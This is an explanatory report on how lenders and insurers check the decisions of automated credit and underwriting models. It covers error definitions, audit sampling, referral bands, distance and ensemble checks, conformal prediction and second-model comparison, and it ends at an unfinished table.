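# Auditing Automated Credit and Insurance Decisions with Second Models and Human Reviewers

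## How automated credit and insurance decisions are made and checked

Lenders use statistical models and rule systems to decide who gets a loan and at what price. Life insurers use them to decide who can buy a policy and in which price class, and health insurers use them to pay or refuse claims. The primary model is the deployed model whose output decides a case, or nearly decides it. A mistake in this model can affect thousands of cases before anyone notices, so many firms get a second judgment on some of its decisions. The checker, which provides that judgment, may be a second model that scores the same cases without deciding them, or a human reviewer, who either decides the case afresh or judges the primary model's decision.

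How much the primary model decides alone varies widely. On the US lending marketplace Upstart, 91% of the loans made in the first half of 2026 involved no human intervention by the company, according to its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026). This figure excludes refused applications. European banks are more cautious. According to the European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a summary of what 13 banks said about their own practice, models mostly support a human decision on credit, and only small retail loans sometimes go through automatically. At some of these banks, though, the "human in the loop" only explains the decision to customers who ask, which is not a useful check.

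### From application to decision

A bank considering a small unsecured personal loan needs little more information than it would for a credit card. The file on a US credit card application typically holds the signed form, a verified identity and evidence of financial capacity, which may include a credit bureau report or score, according to the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) from the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits. The primary model turns these data into a score representing the estimated probability that the applicant will default, meaning stop repaying. The bank then compares the score with a cut-off. Each bank chooses where in its process to use the score and sets the cut-off according to how much risk it is willing to take (FDIC, 2007).

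A bank might set its cut-off at the default probability where expected profit is zero. Suppose it earns $600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,400 on one that defaults. If the probability of default is p, the expected profit is 600(1 − p) − 5,400p, which is zero at p = 10%. A bank that cares only about expected profit would lend below 10% and refuse above it. Real banks add margins for caution, capital and policy.

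Few lenders, however, use a single cutoff between approval and rejection. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), based on interviews by the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes a traffic-light system. The credit bureau's score feeds the bank's internal model, which returns green for approval, red for rejection and yellow for unclear cases, which a risk analyst decides. Front-desk staff can see the scores but have no authority to decide green or red cases. HIIG adds that most widely used systems apply fixed if-then rules. The ECB's banks mainly use models built from decision trees, but the ECB chose them from banks that reported using AI. Either kind of system can be a primary model.

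Mortgage lenders have long sorted applications into the same three groups. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of statements by lenders, academics and advocates, the economist Stanley Longhofer called the groups Yes, No and Maybe, and thought Maybe was by far the largest. A reviewer's decision that replaces the primary model's is usually called an "override". Longhofer objected to the word, arguing that a mortgage score was never meant to be the final decision. His objection is fair for a Maybe, where there is no automated decision to replace, but weaker for a lender that makes nine in ten of its loans without human review.

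Life insurance takes longer and uses more data. Traditionally, an applicant answered health questions and gave blood and urine samples. An underwriter, the employee who judges the risk, then assigned a risk class, which sets the premium. Accelerated underwriting waives the samples and the medical exam for applicants who appear healthy enough from their application and records. The insurer first checks whether the product, the amount of cover and the applicant's age qualify for the accelerated path. In Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025) of 30 US insurers, an average of 59% of applications qualified. The insurer then orders outside records. All 27 insurers in Munich Re's *2024 AUW Survey Results* routinely used prescription histories, driving records and a data exchange through which insurers share information on applicants. Most also used medical claims or electronic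 health records, though often only for some cases.

A rules engine, a predictive model or both then sort the applicants. Those with a clean record get an offer in a risk class without an exam. If the record is doubtful, an underwriter reviews the case or the applicant goes back to the full process, which includes a blood test. Munich Re notes that some programs have no full process and automatically decline anyone who doesn't meet the criteria. In Gen Re's survey, the accelerated path takes a mean of 9 business days, compared with 28 for the traditional one.

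Underwriters still review most of these applications. In the Gen Re survey, only about 12% of applications were eligible for a fully automated decision. Another 47% were eligible for an accelerated process that still involved an underwriter, and 41% went through the traditional process. Munich Re's respondents reported that, on average, 11% of applications were accelerated with no underwriter review, and predicted that 49% of their business would involve no underwriter by 2030. That prediction comes from the people who run the programs, and Munich Re found that acceleration rates had barely changed since 2020.

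### Why firms check before the results are in

Lenders can test a lending decision by waiting to see whether the borrower repays, but this can take years. In mid-2026, Upstart could still only forecast that its personal loans from the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2024 would fall short of their target returns, and it had made many more loans since then. Refused applicants never produce a repayment record, so lenders can't test refusals this way.

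Life insurers wait much longer, because they learn the outcome when the customer dies. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders of a certain age and class, and expects one in 1,000, or ten in total, to die each year. If dropping the blood test raised mortality by 10%, it would expect eleven deaths, but chance alone moves the yearly count by about three in either direction, so the difference would take years of claims to detect. Insurers therefore estimate the difference, which the industry calls mortality slippage, by comparing the *expected* mortality of policies issued without the fluid test or exam with that of fully underwritten ones. Two-thirds of the companies that answered Gen Re's question about slippage put theirs between 6% and 15%. These estimates are based on what a fuller assessment would have found about the applicants, and on hardly any actual deaths so far.

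### What counts as an error

Checking a decision before its outcome is known requires another standard, the reference decision, which is the decision a fuller assessment of the same case would give. A decision that differs from the reference decision is an error. For a mortgage, the fuller assessment might be a complete re-examination of the loan file. For life insurance, it might be full underwriting with blood and urine tests, and an error can be a wrong risk class as well as a wrong approval or refusal.

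A borrower can default even when the decision to lend was sound. Suppose the bank that breaks even at a 10% default probability has an applicant whose true probability, given everything anyone could know that day, is 4%. The expected profit is $360, so the bank lends. Eight months later, the borrower's employer closes and the borrower stops paying. The decision was still sound, because the bank should expect about four of every 100 such loans to default and still make $36,000 on the hundred. Approving an applicant who inflated his income and whose true probability is 25% is an error, because the expected result is a loss of $900. But three times out of four he will repay, and nobody will ever look at the file.

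Mortgage quality control follows this logic. Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from US lenders, reviews both performing and non-performing loans, mainly to confirm that they meet its underwriting and eligibility requirements (Fannie Mae, 2019). Upstart says that its own results depend partly on factors its models do not predict, such as the state of the economy.

Under this definition, a decision can match the reference decision and still be a bad one. The reference is itself a judgment that people make from documents and guidelines, so it can be wrong if the guidelines are wrong. However, the definition gives an answer within weeks, and luck does not distort that answer.

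### When to check, and which cases

A firm can check a decision before it takes effect, while the firm can still change the loan or policy, or afterwards. It can select cases at random (a random audit) or because they look suspicious (a targeted audit).

| | Random audit | Targeted audit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision takes effect | Full underwriting for some life applicants drawn by chance from those who qualified to skip it | Review of mortgage files that show signs of misstatement, ahead of closing |
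| After the decision takes effect | Monthly chance sample of closed mortgages | Review of mortgages whose borrowers missed payments soon after closing |

How a firm selects decisions to audit determines what it can conclude from the results. Suppose 200 of 10,000 approvals are errors. A random audit of 500 should find about ten, so the firm can infer that roughly 2% of all its approvals are wrong. A targeted audit of 500 decisions flagged for closer review might find 60. That gives the firm six times as many errors to repair, but the 12% rate describes only the flagged cases. Fannie Mae's *D1-3-01, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires lenders to use both random and targeted selection after closing. The lender calculates its defect rate from a random 10% of its monthly production or a statistically valid sample. It also selects loans with a higher potential for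 error or fraud, including early payment defaults, and this discretionary sample may supplement the random one but not replace it. An early default is a reason to review a loan, but whether the approval was an error depends on what the reviewer finds in the file.

Fannie Mae's *D1-2-01, Lender Prefunding Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires lenders to review loans early enough to correct them before closing, using reviewers who had no part in originating, processing or underwriting the loan. Reviewers may re-examine the underwriting decision using the full file or check one component, such as income. The sample reviewed before closing must include loans with a greater chance of errors, misrepresentation or fraud. A review after closing has the advantage of a complete file, but the money has already been paid out. The lender has 90 days from the month of disbursement to finish the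 whole cycle.

Life insurers combine these forms of checking in different ways. In Gen Re's survey, 59% used random holdouts (top left of the table), and 41% obtained a statement from the customer's doctor after issuing the policy. Among companies that could estimate the volume, holdouts covered an average of 9% of applications and doctors' statements 11%.

Fannie Mae samples only loans that a lender made or was about to make, so its reviews cannot find creditworthy applicants whom the lender turned away. Finding them requires reviewing denied applications. Fifth Third Bank, in its statement to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, described a weekly committee that took a second look at every mortgage the bank had denied to a minority applicant. This is also a targeted audit, because cases were selected by the applicant's group and the denial.

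### Auditing a decision and validating a model

These checks all concern single decisions, whereas model validation, the main subject of bank guidance on model risk, assesses the model as a whole. A validator might check whether about 4% of the loans that the model scored at a 4% default probability did default, or whether riskier applicants generally get worse scores. The banks in the ECB workshops have experts review a model's parameters during development and testing, then monitor its performance and whether its output is plausible.

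A model may pass every aggregate test and still refuse a particular person who should have had the loan. The error may also come from outside the model. If a loan officer types the wrong income into Desktop Underwriter, Fannie Mae's automated system, it can correctly calculate "Approve/Eligible" from a false number. This is why a full-file review under Fannie Mae's rules includes the data that the lender entered. But reviewing a single file cannot show that a 4% estimate should have been 6%, because that takes evidence from many loans.

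### What a disagreement may point to

When a checker would have decided differently from the primary model, the disagreement may point to any of five things.

1. **A missing input.** A mortgage applicant on parental leave shows a low income, and the model has no field for the date when full pay resumes.
2. **A kind of case absent from the training data.** A life insurance applicant has a disease so rare that almost no past policyholder had it.
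3. **A wrongly learned relationship.** A card model treats a run of credit inquiries as distress when the applicant was comparing offers.
4. **A relationship that has changed since training.** Borrowing from finance companies once went with default, and after better regulation of those companies it no longer does.
5. **Mere noise between equally good judges.** Two experienced underwriters place the same applicant, with borderline blood pressure, in neighboring risk classes.

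Practitioners comment most on missing inputs. Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo Home Mortgage, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, observed that overrides occur most often when a score omits important risk factors, and that a high override rate may mean the lender should rebuild the score. The parental-leave case has occurred in practice. An adviser told HIIG about parents who had looked impossible to finance until a caseworker said to process the application manually. A false value also counts as a missing input, because the true value is missing. An Oakland counseling center estimated that at least half the credit reports its counselors reviewed contained errors, though people who seek credit counseling are not a random sample.

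A scoring model may have a relevant fact about an applicant but no basis for weighing it, because its data contain few or no similar cases. Longhofer wrote that some factors occur too infrequently for a scoring model to assess accurately, such as old missed payments caused by a documented illness from which the applicant has recovered.

Wrongly learned relationships are harder to prove than missing inputs. In early 1996 Lawrence Lindsey, then a governor of the Federal Reserve Board, was refused a Toys "R" Us store card, apparently because of too many credit inquiries. But inquiries may well predict default across all applicants and mislead only about someone with a secure job and a high salary, as Lindsey had. If the score ignored his job and salary, the problem was a missing input rather than a wrongly learned relationship.

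Changed relationships arise because deployed models usually stay fixed until someone retrains them, while the economy keeps changing. *AI’s impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the 13 banks lets a model continue learning after deployment, because the banks want it to be stable and auditable. Upstart publishes an index of how economic conditions affect the repayment risk of its unsecured personal loans. The index was about 1.50 in June 2026, meaning that those conditions added roughly 50% to the risk relative to the baseline. An applicant with an 8% risk in baseline conditions would then have a 12% risk, which exceeds the 10% cut-off used above, even if nothing in the applicant's file had changed.

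Disagreements caused by noise cluster near the cut-off. If the primary model estimates an applicant's risk at 9.8% and a second model estimates it at 10.3%, one approves the applicant and the other refuses, but their estimates of the expected profit are $12 and minus $18, so the decision makes little difference to profit. A reviewer who finds a refused applicant with a risk of 4% has found a much more costly mistake.

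Any of the five can also occur on the checker's side. A second model may lack an input that the primary model has, and a reviewer may be applying a rule of thumb from ten years ago. One disputed file is seldom enough to identify the cause. Forty disputed files that all concern parents on leave are almost enough, and they also suggest a fix, which is to collect the date when full pay resumes. Retraining the model on the old fields would not help those parents.

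## Choosing which decisions get a second check

A lender will find those forty files about parents on leave only if its selection method flags them for review. Firms use several methods, often together. These differ mainly in whether they compare an application with a written limit, the cut-off, past applicants, the output of other models, or nothing.

### Fixed rules and input ranges

The simplest flags are if-then rules on the fields of the application. The firm sets a lower and an upper limit for each field, often the lowest and highest values in the training data. The system flags any application with a value outside the limits, a blank required field, or two fields that contradict each other, such as an age of 22 and 15 years with the same employer. These rules need no outcome data, and staff can explain every flag in a sentence.

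A range check looks at one field at a time, so it misses odd combinations of ordinary values unless someone anticipated them. It also accepts plausible false values. *Tabular Foundation Models in Risk Management* (Huang, 2026) used credit applications from De Lage Landen, an equipment-finance company owned by Rabobank. A single category in the data covered both true zeros and missing values. In data like these, a business with no debts can look the same as one whose debts nobody recorded, and no limit on the field will separate them.

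### A band around the cut-off

A band uses only the primary model's output. It flags every applicant whose estimated default probability is close to the cut-off, like the yellow group in the traffic-light system HIIG described. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) worked out when a system should decline to decide. In terms of losses, it should pass a case on when the expected loss from its best available decision exceeds the loss from passing the case on.

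For a loan, let p be the probability of default, L the loss on a bad loan, G the gain forgone by refusing a good one, and r the cost of a review, including the reviewer's own mistakes. Approving costs pL on average and refusing costs (1 − p)G, so Chow's rule is to refer the applicant when

min(pL, (1 − p)G) > r

Suppose L is $5,000, G is $600 and r is $300.

| Default probability | Expected cost of approving | Expected cost of refusing | Cost of review | Cheapest option |
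|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 | $588 | $300 | Approve |
| 8% | $400 | $552 | $300 | Review |
| 30% | $1,500 | $420 | $300 | Review |
| 60% | $3,000 | $240 | $300 | Refuse |

Approving costs more than a review when p is above 6%, and refusing costs more than a review when p is below 50%. The lender should therefore refer everyone between 6% and 50%. Without reviewers, it would use a single cut-off at G/(L + G), or 10.7%, so the referral band extends less than five percentage points below the cut-off and almost 40 above it. At the cut-off, approving and refusing each cost about $536, so the lender should refer nobody if a review costs more than that.

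Treating r as a constant is a simplification. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) instead uses the price of the review plus the reviewer's error rate times the cost of the mistake. If a review takes $200 of staff time and the reviewer gets 10% of cases wrong, the band shrinks to between 5.7% and 32.7%, because mistakes about riskier applicants cost more. Under Chow's rule, the right answer depends on whether the borrower will repay, which no reviewer can know at the time of the decision. A lender that counts mistakes only when the reviewer departs from the reference decision will therefore set r too low and refer too many people.

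Huang tested a manual-review band on De Lage Landen's North American applications. The model estimated the probability that an application had been declined, so its decisions were checked against the recorded decisions, not repayment. Huang looked for the narrowest band that kept at least 90% of automatic approvals and at least 90% of automatic refusals consistent with those records. On 10,187 test applications, the system approved 27.3%, refused 29.4% and sent 43.3% to manual review. Of the 5,772 automatic decisions, which no reviewer would have seen, 452 (7.8%) differed from the recorded decision, including 264 approvals of applications on record as declined.

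A wider band catches more of these but sends more applications to review. When Huang raised the confidence required for an automatic decision from 70% to 90%, wrong approvals fell from 568 to 88, but the share going to review rose from 17% to 59%. Bad training labels also add to the review workload. After Huang flipped 5% of the labels at random, meeting the 90% standard required reviewing 61% of applications, up from 41%. A lender whose past decisions contain many errors may be able to automate much less than it hoped.

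Fumera and colleagues showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates of p contain errors. These errors can affect some groups more than others. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a fintech lender, found that a race-blind risk model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default. A borrower with a true risk of 8% and an estimate of 5% would fall below the band in the example and get the loan without review.

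The rule can fail badly for an applicant unlike anyone in the training data. Suppose the model learned from salaried employees, and the applicant is a farmer who receives one large payment a year. The farmer applies just after the harvest, when the bank balance is high, and the model returns p = 2%. Approval seems to cost $100, so the lender approves without a review. But the 2% is a guess based on people with monthly paychecks. If there is a one-in-five chance that the farmer's true risk is 40% rather than 2%, the average risk is 9.6%, approval costs $480, and the lender would refer the case under the same rule.

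The value of p alone doesn't show how many similar applicants the estimate is based on. The online textbook chapter *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty for Credit Scores* gives the example of two applicants who both score 7%, one who resembles the training data and one in a region where the model has almost no signal. A band treats both applicants the same because their scores are equal.

### Distance from the training data

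To identify an unfamiliar applicant like the farmer, a lender can compare the application with the training data, without using the model's output. Lenders can expect such applicants because a model learns mostly from the kinds of people the lender already approved. *Two-stage Modeling for Prediction with Confidence* (2022) sets out to address this problem. Conditions can also change for all applicants at once, as they did in the pandemic.

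A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Enhancing Claim Classification with Feature Extraction from Anomaly-Detection-Derived Routine and Peculiarity Profiles* (2022) used to score how unusual insurance claims were. For an applicant with values x, it is

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ holds the average of each variable and Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much the variables vary and how far they move together. Suppose income and housing costs have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant who is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. One whose income is two standard deviations *below* average and whose housing costs are two above has a distance of 6.3. A range check would pass both, since each value is ordinary by itself.

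An isolation forest does a similar job for data with many fields. It repeatedly splits the training data at random and counts the splits needed to separate a case from the others. Unusual cases need few. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) trained one on accepted loan applicants and used it to score how different the rejected ones were, on the grounds that a model's predictions become less reliable the further an applicant is from its training data. But according to *Isolation Forest in Novelty Detection Scenario* (2025), the forest makes its splits without using new cases, so a new case far outside the training data can fall into an existing branch and look normal.

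Distance checks also miss anything the inputs don't record. A parent on leave has a low income, as thousands of past applicants did, so the application is close to the training data and the check doesn't flag it. Distance checks flag many harmless cases too, because they count any unusual value, whether or not it is related to repayment.

There is little evidence on how well such warnings work for lending, and results from medicine, which uses similar tables of mixed data, are discouraging. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested a wide range of uncertainty estimates on medical records to see whether they could identify patients from groups absent from the training data. Almost none did so convincingly. Comparisons of outlier detectors have also relied on few datasets. The standard benchmark contained only 57 until *MacrOData* (Chen and Akoglu, 2026) assembled 2,446 more.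 Changes in the population do affect credit models. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) includes repayment of home-equity credit lines among 15 tasks chosen because even well-tuned models lose accuracy under such changes.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models that a firm trains for the same task with small differences, such as different random starting points or resamples of the training data. Every model scores the applicant, and the firm flags the case if the models disagree. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that plentiful data should lead the models to similar answers, so wide variation among them suggests missing knowledge.

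*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) tested ensembles of models that differed only in their random seed. Each ensemble abstained unless its vote was too lopsided to be chance. The tests used two public credit datasets, one of 1,000 German loan applicants and one of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. Ensembles of ten models abstained on 29.1% of the German cases and 3.9% of the Taiwanese ones, and ensembles of 20 abstained on 16.5% and 2.3%. Ensembles of five abstained on every case, because even a unanimous vote did not meet the usual 5% standard. Five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16, or about 6%.

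On the Taiwanese data, agreement between models was a weak sign that a prediction was correct. An ensemble of ten models that decided a case only when they agreed was right in about 83% of the cases it decided, against 82% for an ordinary ensemble that decided every case. Roughly one in six of its confident predictions was therefore wrong. Some of those customers will have defaulted through bad luck that no model could foresee, but the ensemble did not flag the other errors either.

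The models in an ensemble may well agree about the farmer too. Models built from decision trees give anyone beyond the edge of the training data the same prediction as the people at the edge. If all the models were trained on the same salaried employees, they could all predict close to 2%.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a model's score into a set of plausible outcomes, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true one. The firm first sets aside past cases with known outcomes that the model was not trained on. For each case, it calculates a nonconformity score, commonly 1 minus the probability the model gave the actual outcome. With 999 such cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. For a new applicant, the firm calculates a score for "repays" and another for "defaults", and keeps each outcome whose score does not exceed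 the threshold. The system decides automatically if one outcome remains, and flags the case if both or neither remain.

The 90% applies to all applicants together, and most people repay, so the method can reach it while doing badly on defaulters. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal ran it on 15 datasets, including the 30,000 Taiwanese card customers, of whom 22% defaulted. With one threshold, the sets contained the true outcome for only 57.7% of the defaulters. A separate threshold for each outcome raised this to 90.3%. They also assigned costs close to those in the loan example, with a missed default costing ten times as much as refusing a good customer, and a review costing half as much as refusing one. Sending flagged cases to reviewers then cut expected losses by 13.6% compared with a single cut-off tuned to the same costs. But averaged over all 15 datasets, separate thresholds flagged 38%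 of cases, and the version adjusted for costs flagged 72%.

A method can meet its coverage target and still get many automatic decisions wrong. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, point out that coverage measures how often the set contains the true outcome, and a set with both outcomes always does. Suppose the target is 90% coverage and, of 1,000 future defaulters, 800 get both outcomes and go to review, 100 get "defaults", and 100 get "repays". The method has met its target, yet half of the 200 automatic decisions are wrong. Rava and Gang instead limit the rate of wrong decisions among the defaulters whom the system decides, set a separate limit for the repayers it decides, and leave as few cases undecided as those limits allow. Both limits hold with a chosen high probability even if the share of defaulters changes, as long as defaulters and repayers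 each still look as they did before. They applied the procedure to credit-default prediction.

None of this gets the farmer's application a second check. When there are two outcomes and the nonconformity score depends only on p, conformal prediction just flags another band of p values. If the prediction set includes "defaults" when p is at least 8% and "repays" when p is at most 35%, both outcomes are in the set for everyone between 8% and 35%, so the system flags those applicants and approves the farmer at 2%. With the score that Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal use, the set is empty only when p falls in a gap between the two thresholds. That can happen with an ordinary applicant, so an empty set is not the sign of an atypical case that they take it to be.

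The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same population as the ones set aside. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for kidney disease. Four met the 90% coverage target on patients from the original dataset, but none reached 25% on patients from another source.

Insurers can use the same method for claim amounts. *Conformal prediction of future insurance claims in the regression problem* (Hong, 2025) produced ranges for the size of future claims from simulated and real data, mainly for European capital requirements. An insurer could refer applications for a second check when the range spans two premium classes, but this new use would need its own test.

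Conformal methods can flag some groups more often than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that past discrimination and under-representation can make some loan applicants' credit histories noisier or less complete, which makes predictions about them more uncertain. In *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off*, Tasar (2025) found that one possible remedy, setting a separate threshold for each group, widened the gap in referral rates between men and women from 6.1 to 24.7 percentage points on the German credit data and from 3.4 to 7.7 on the Taiwanese data. The German result is less reliable because the test sets had only 200 applicants. Whether referral helps or burdens applicants depends on the quality and speed of the review.

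The set may also not help the reviewer much. A reviewer who sees "repays or defaults" learns only that the model is unsure. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the value of such sets for human decisions remains elusive, because coverage has no clear relation to the decision maker's goals.

### Random draws

In a random draw, the firm gives every decision a known chance of a second check, regardless of what the application contains. Life insurers' random holdouts work this way. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) describes how the US lending platform LendingClub randomly picked some borrowers for verification even when it did not require a review. Most errors go undetected because the sample leaves out most decisions, but every kind of error has some chance of being found, including kinds that nobody thought to write a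 rule for.

How many cases does a firm need? If a share e of all decisions are errors, the chance that n random cases contain none is (1 − e)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the firm needs (1 − e)ⁿ to be 0.05 or less, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3/e

A random sample needs 299 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one error if the error rate is 1%, and 2,995 if the rate is 0.1%. These figures assume that the checker recognizes every error. A checker who recognizes 70% of them would need 427 cases at the 1% rate. Measuring the error rate takes many more cases than finding one error. Estimating a 1% rate to within half a percentage point requires about 1,500.

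Every targeted audit also needs a random sample, like the one Fannie Mae requires. Suppose a lender flags 1,000 of 10,000 decisions, and reviewers find 80 errors among them. If nobody checks the other 9,000, the lender can't tell whether the flags caught 80 of 90 errors or 80 of 400. It may then adjust its flags to find more errors like those 80 and keep missing other kinds.

A random sample with no errors can still leave many errors undetected. If the lender checks 299 of the unflagged decisions and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that their error rate is below about 1%. That still allows up to 90 errors among the 9,000 unflagged decisions, and with that many, the flagged decisions would include fewer than half of all errors. If the lender checks 900 and finds none, the limit at the same confidence falls to about 30 errors, and the flagged decisions would include at least 73% of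 the total.

The lender can also combine the two audits into one estimate. It reviews all the flagged decisions and one in 20 of the rest, then counts each error in the second group 20 times. If the 450 unflagged cases it reviews contain three errors, they add 60 to the 80 errors found among flagged decisions, for an estimated total of 140, or 1.4% of all decisions. The estimate is rough because it relies on only three errors in the unflagged group, but 80 alone would have been much too low.

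Random samples often miss rare cases. If one applicant in 500 is a farmer with a single yearly payment, a sample of 299 will include no such farmers more often than not. A lender that worries about these applicants therefore still needs distance checks or a written rule.

Random reviews can also help improve the flags. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes an "audit model" trained on a small sample of current cases to predict where an older model will be wrong. Its inputs can include distance from the training data, the older model's confidence and disagreement within an ensemble. The team, from the University of Southern California and the bank Capital One, tested it on tumor images, 90% from the hospital where the old model was trained and 10% from another, using 200 to 2,000 labeled images. Standard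 conformal prediction, which gives each image a set of possible labels, included the correct label 90% of the time overall but less often where the old model was unreliable. The audit model included the correct label more often on those images while keeping the sets about as small.

The team did not test it on loans. A lender could use reviewers' decisions on a random sample as labels instead of waiting to see whether loans are repaid. But 2,000 random reviews at a 1% error rate would give a model only about 20 errors to learn from.

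## Running a second model against the first

Lenders may have too few reviewed errors to train a second model, but most also have years of repayment records they can train it on. Scoring costs very little, so a lender can run the second model on every decision and save its reviewers for the cases where the two models disagree.

### Building the second model

The lender chooses the second model's training records, inputs and method, tests the model, and then freezes it, because changing it partway through would make its early and late scores hard to compare. Every application then goes to both models at the same time, and the primary model's output decides the case. The lender stores the second model's score where loan officers can't see it, since an officer who knew it might treat the applicant differently.

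Running the second model on old applications gives results within days, but they are reliable only if the lender restores each file to what it held on the decision date. A credit report pulled today for someone who applied two years ago may already list the missed payments that the model is supposed to predict. The second model would then look far more accurate than it would have been at the time.

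Upstart tests its current lending model and a candidate replacement on the same borrowers, according to *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a report by Relman Colfax, the civil rights law firm that monitored the model. Upstart randomly divides its past borrowers into equal parts, trains both models on all parts but one, and measures their errors on the part left out. It repeats this until each part has served as the test. Because the models share the same test parts, a group of borrowers that is unusually hard to predict raises the errors of both. Upstart collects at least 15 paired differences in error between the models and generally adopts the candidate if it beats the current model by more than chance would explain.

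Upstart also retrains the current model on the same recent data as the candidate, because otherwise the candidate might win just by having newer records. An auditor would also want to test the deployed model without retraining it, because retraining can repair one of the faults an audit looks for, which is that a relationship in the data has changed since the model was trained. Comparing the deployed model with its retrained copy measures the effect of old data, and comparing that copy with the candidate measures the effect of the new design.

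### Comparing the decisions

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, of which a fuller assessment would approve 6,000 and refuse 4,000. The primary model gets 8% of each group wrong, and the second model gets 10% wrong. Suppose their errors are also conditionally independent, meaning that among applicants with the same right answer, the second model is equally likely to err whether or not the primary model did.

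| Primary model | Second model | Applications | Primary model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 5,000 | 32 |
| Approve | Refuse | 840 | 288 |
| Refuse | Approve | 800 | 432 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 3,360 | 48 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 800 |

The models disagree on 1,640 applications, including 720 of the primary model's 800 errors. A lender reviewing 1,640 applications at random would find only about 131 errors. Reviewing the disagreements misses the other 80 errors because both models got those cases wrong, which makes them indistinguishable from correct agreements.

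The primary model is right in 920 of the 1,640 disagreements, or 56%. If the primary model's error rate is p and the second model's is q, the primary model is wrong and the second model right in a share p(1 − q) of all cases. The primary model is right and the second model wrong in a share q(1 − p), which is larger whenever q is larger than p. A lender that followed the second model in every disagreement would be using it for every decision, and the lender's error rate would rise from 8% to 10%. The gain comes from sending the disagreements to a reviewer who can look further into the file.

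When the two models disagree, the primary model is wrong in 54% of the cases it refuses and 34% of those it approves. Most applicants in this example deserve a loan, so a refusal is more likely to be a mistake even before the models are compared. A lender with time for only 800 reviews would find the most errors among the disputed refusals, although a wrong approval may cost it more.

A less accurate second model can still catch many errors, but it requires more reviews. If the two models' errors are independent, the share of errors caught equals the second model's accuracy. If the second model got 30% of cases wrong, the lender would have to review 3,320 files to catch 560 of the 800 errors. Tossing a coin for each applicant would produce 5,000 disagreements and catch 400 errors, so 8% of the reviewed files would contain errors, the same rate as in files chosen at random.

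Real models usually do worse than this example suggests, because two models trained on similar records tend to be wrong about the same people. To measure how much worse, the lender also needs to review a random sample of the cases where the models agree, as with any targeted audit. A random 300 of those 8,360 cases would contain about three errors if the models erred independently. Finding 15 would strongly suggest that they don't.

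### Comparing the scores

Two models can lead to the same approval but give very different estimates of the risk. If the primary model estimates an applicant's probability of default at 2% and the second model estimates it at 9%, the applicant gets the loan either way at the 10% cut-off used earlier. But the expected profit is $480 by the first estimate and $60 by the second, and a lender that sets interest rates by risk would charge very different rates. A lender should therefore compare the predicted default probabilities as well as the decisions.

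Some differences in score come only from scale. If the second model's estimates of default risk are 1.3 times the primary model's for every applicant, both models rank the applicants identically, but someone at 8% on the primary model gets 10.4% on the second and would be refused. The lender should first compare each model's average estimate with actual defaults and correct any that is too high or too low. The remaining differences are in which applicants each model rates as riskier. The lender can sort these by size and check whether the applicants with the largest differences have something in common, such as farm income.

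The lender can eventually use repayment records to help judge which model was more accurate. The table shows 840 applicants whom the primary model approved and the second model would have refused. Suppose their average estimated default risk is 6% under the primary model and 14% under the second. The lender should see about 50 defaults if the primary model is right on average and about 118 if the second model is.

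The second model may also add something useful even if it is less accurate overall. To find out, the lender can run a regression of the outcome on both scores:

logit P(default) = a + b · logit(p₁) + c · logit(p₂)

Here p₁ is the primary model's estimate, p₂ is the second model's, and logit(p) is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the second model adds nothing, c should be close to zero. If c is clearly positive, the lender can predict default better with both scores than with the primary model's alone. Suppose the regression gives a = 0, b = 0.6 and c = 0.4. An applicant at 8% on the primary model and 20% on the second has a combined estimate of 11.7%. The lender would have approved this applicant using the primary model alone, but would not using the combined estimate.

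The regression is fair only if neither model was trained on the loans in it. A positive c doesn't prove the second model has information the primary model lacks, because two imperfect estimates from the same inputs often predict better together when some of their mistakes cancel out. The regression also leaves out refused applicants, who have no repayment record. In the example, these include the 800 people the second model would have approved, who account for more than half of the primary model's errors.

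### Same inputs or new ones

A second model with the same inputs can expose a relationship that the primary model learned badly. Suppose having many loans raises the risk of default only for people with little savings. A simple scorecard, which adds up points for each field, would deduct the same number of points from everyone with many loans. A model built from decision trees can learn the exception. The two models would then give different scores to people with many loans and large savings, and the lender could check how those people had repaid.

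The faults a second model can reveal depend largely on what the lender changes in it. A second model that uses the same inputs as the first can't expose a missing input. Both models will probably refuse the parent on leave, so the case will be among the 3,360 joint refusals, which nobody has a reason to review. If the second model also used payroll records, it might give the parent a much lower risk, and the lender would at least see a disagreement.

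| What the lender changes | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
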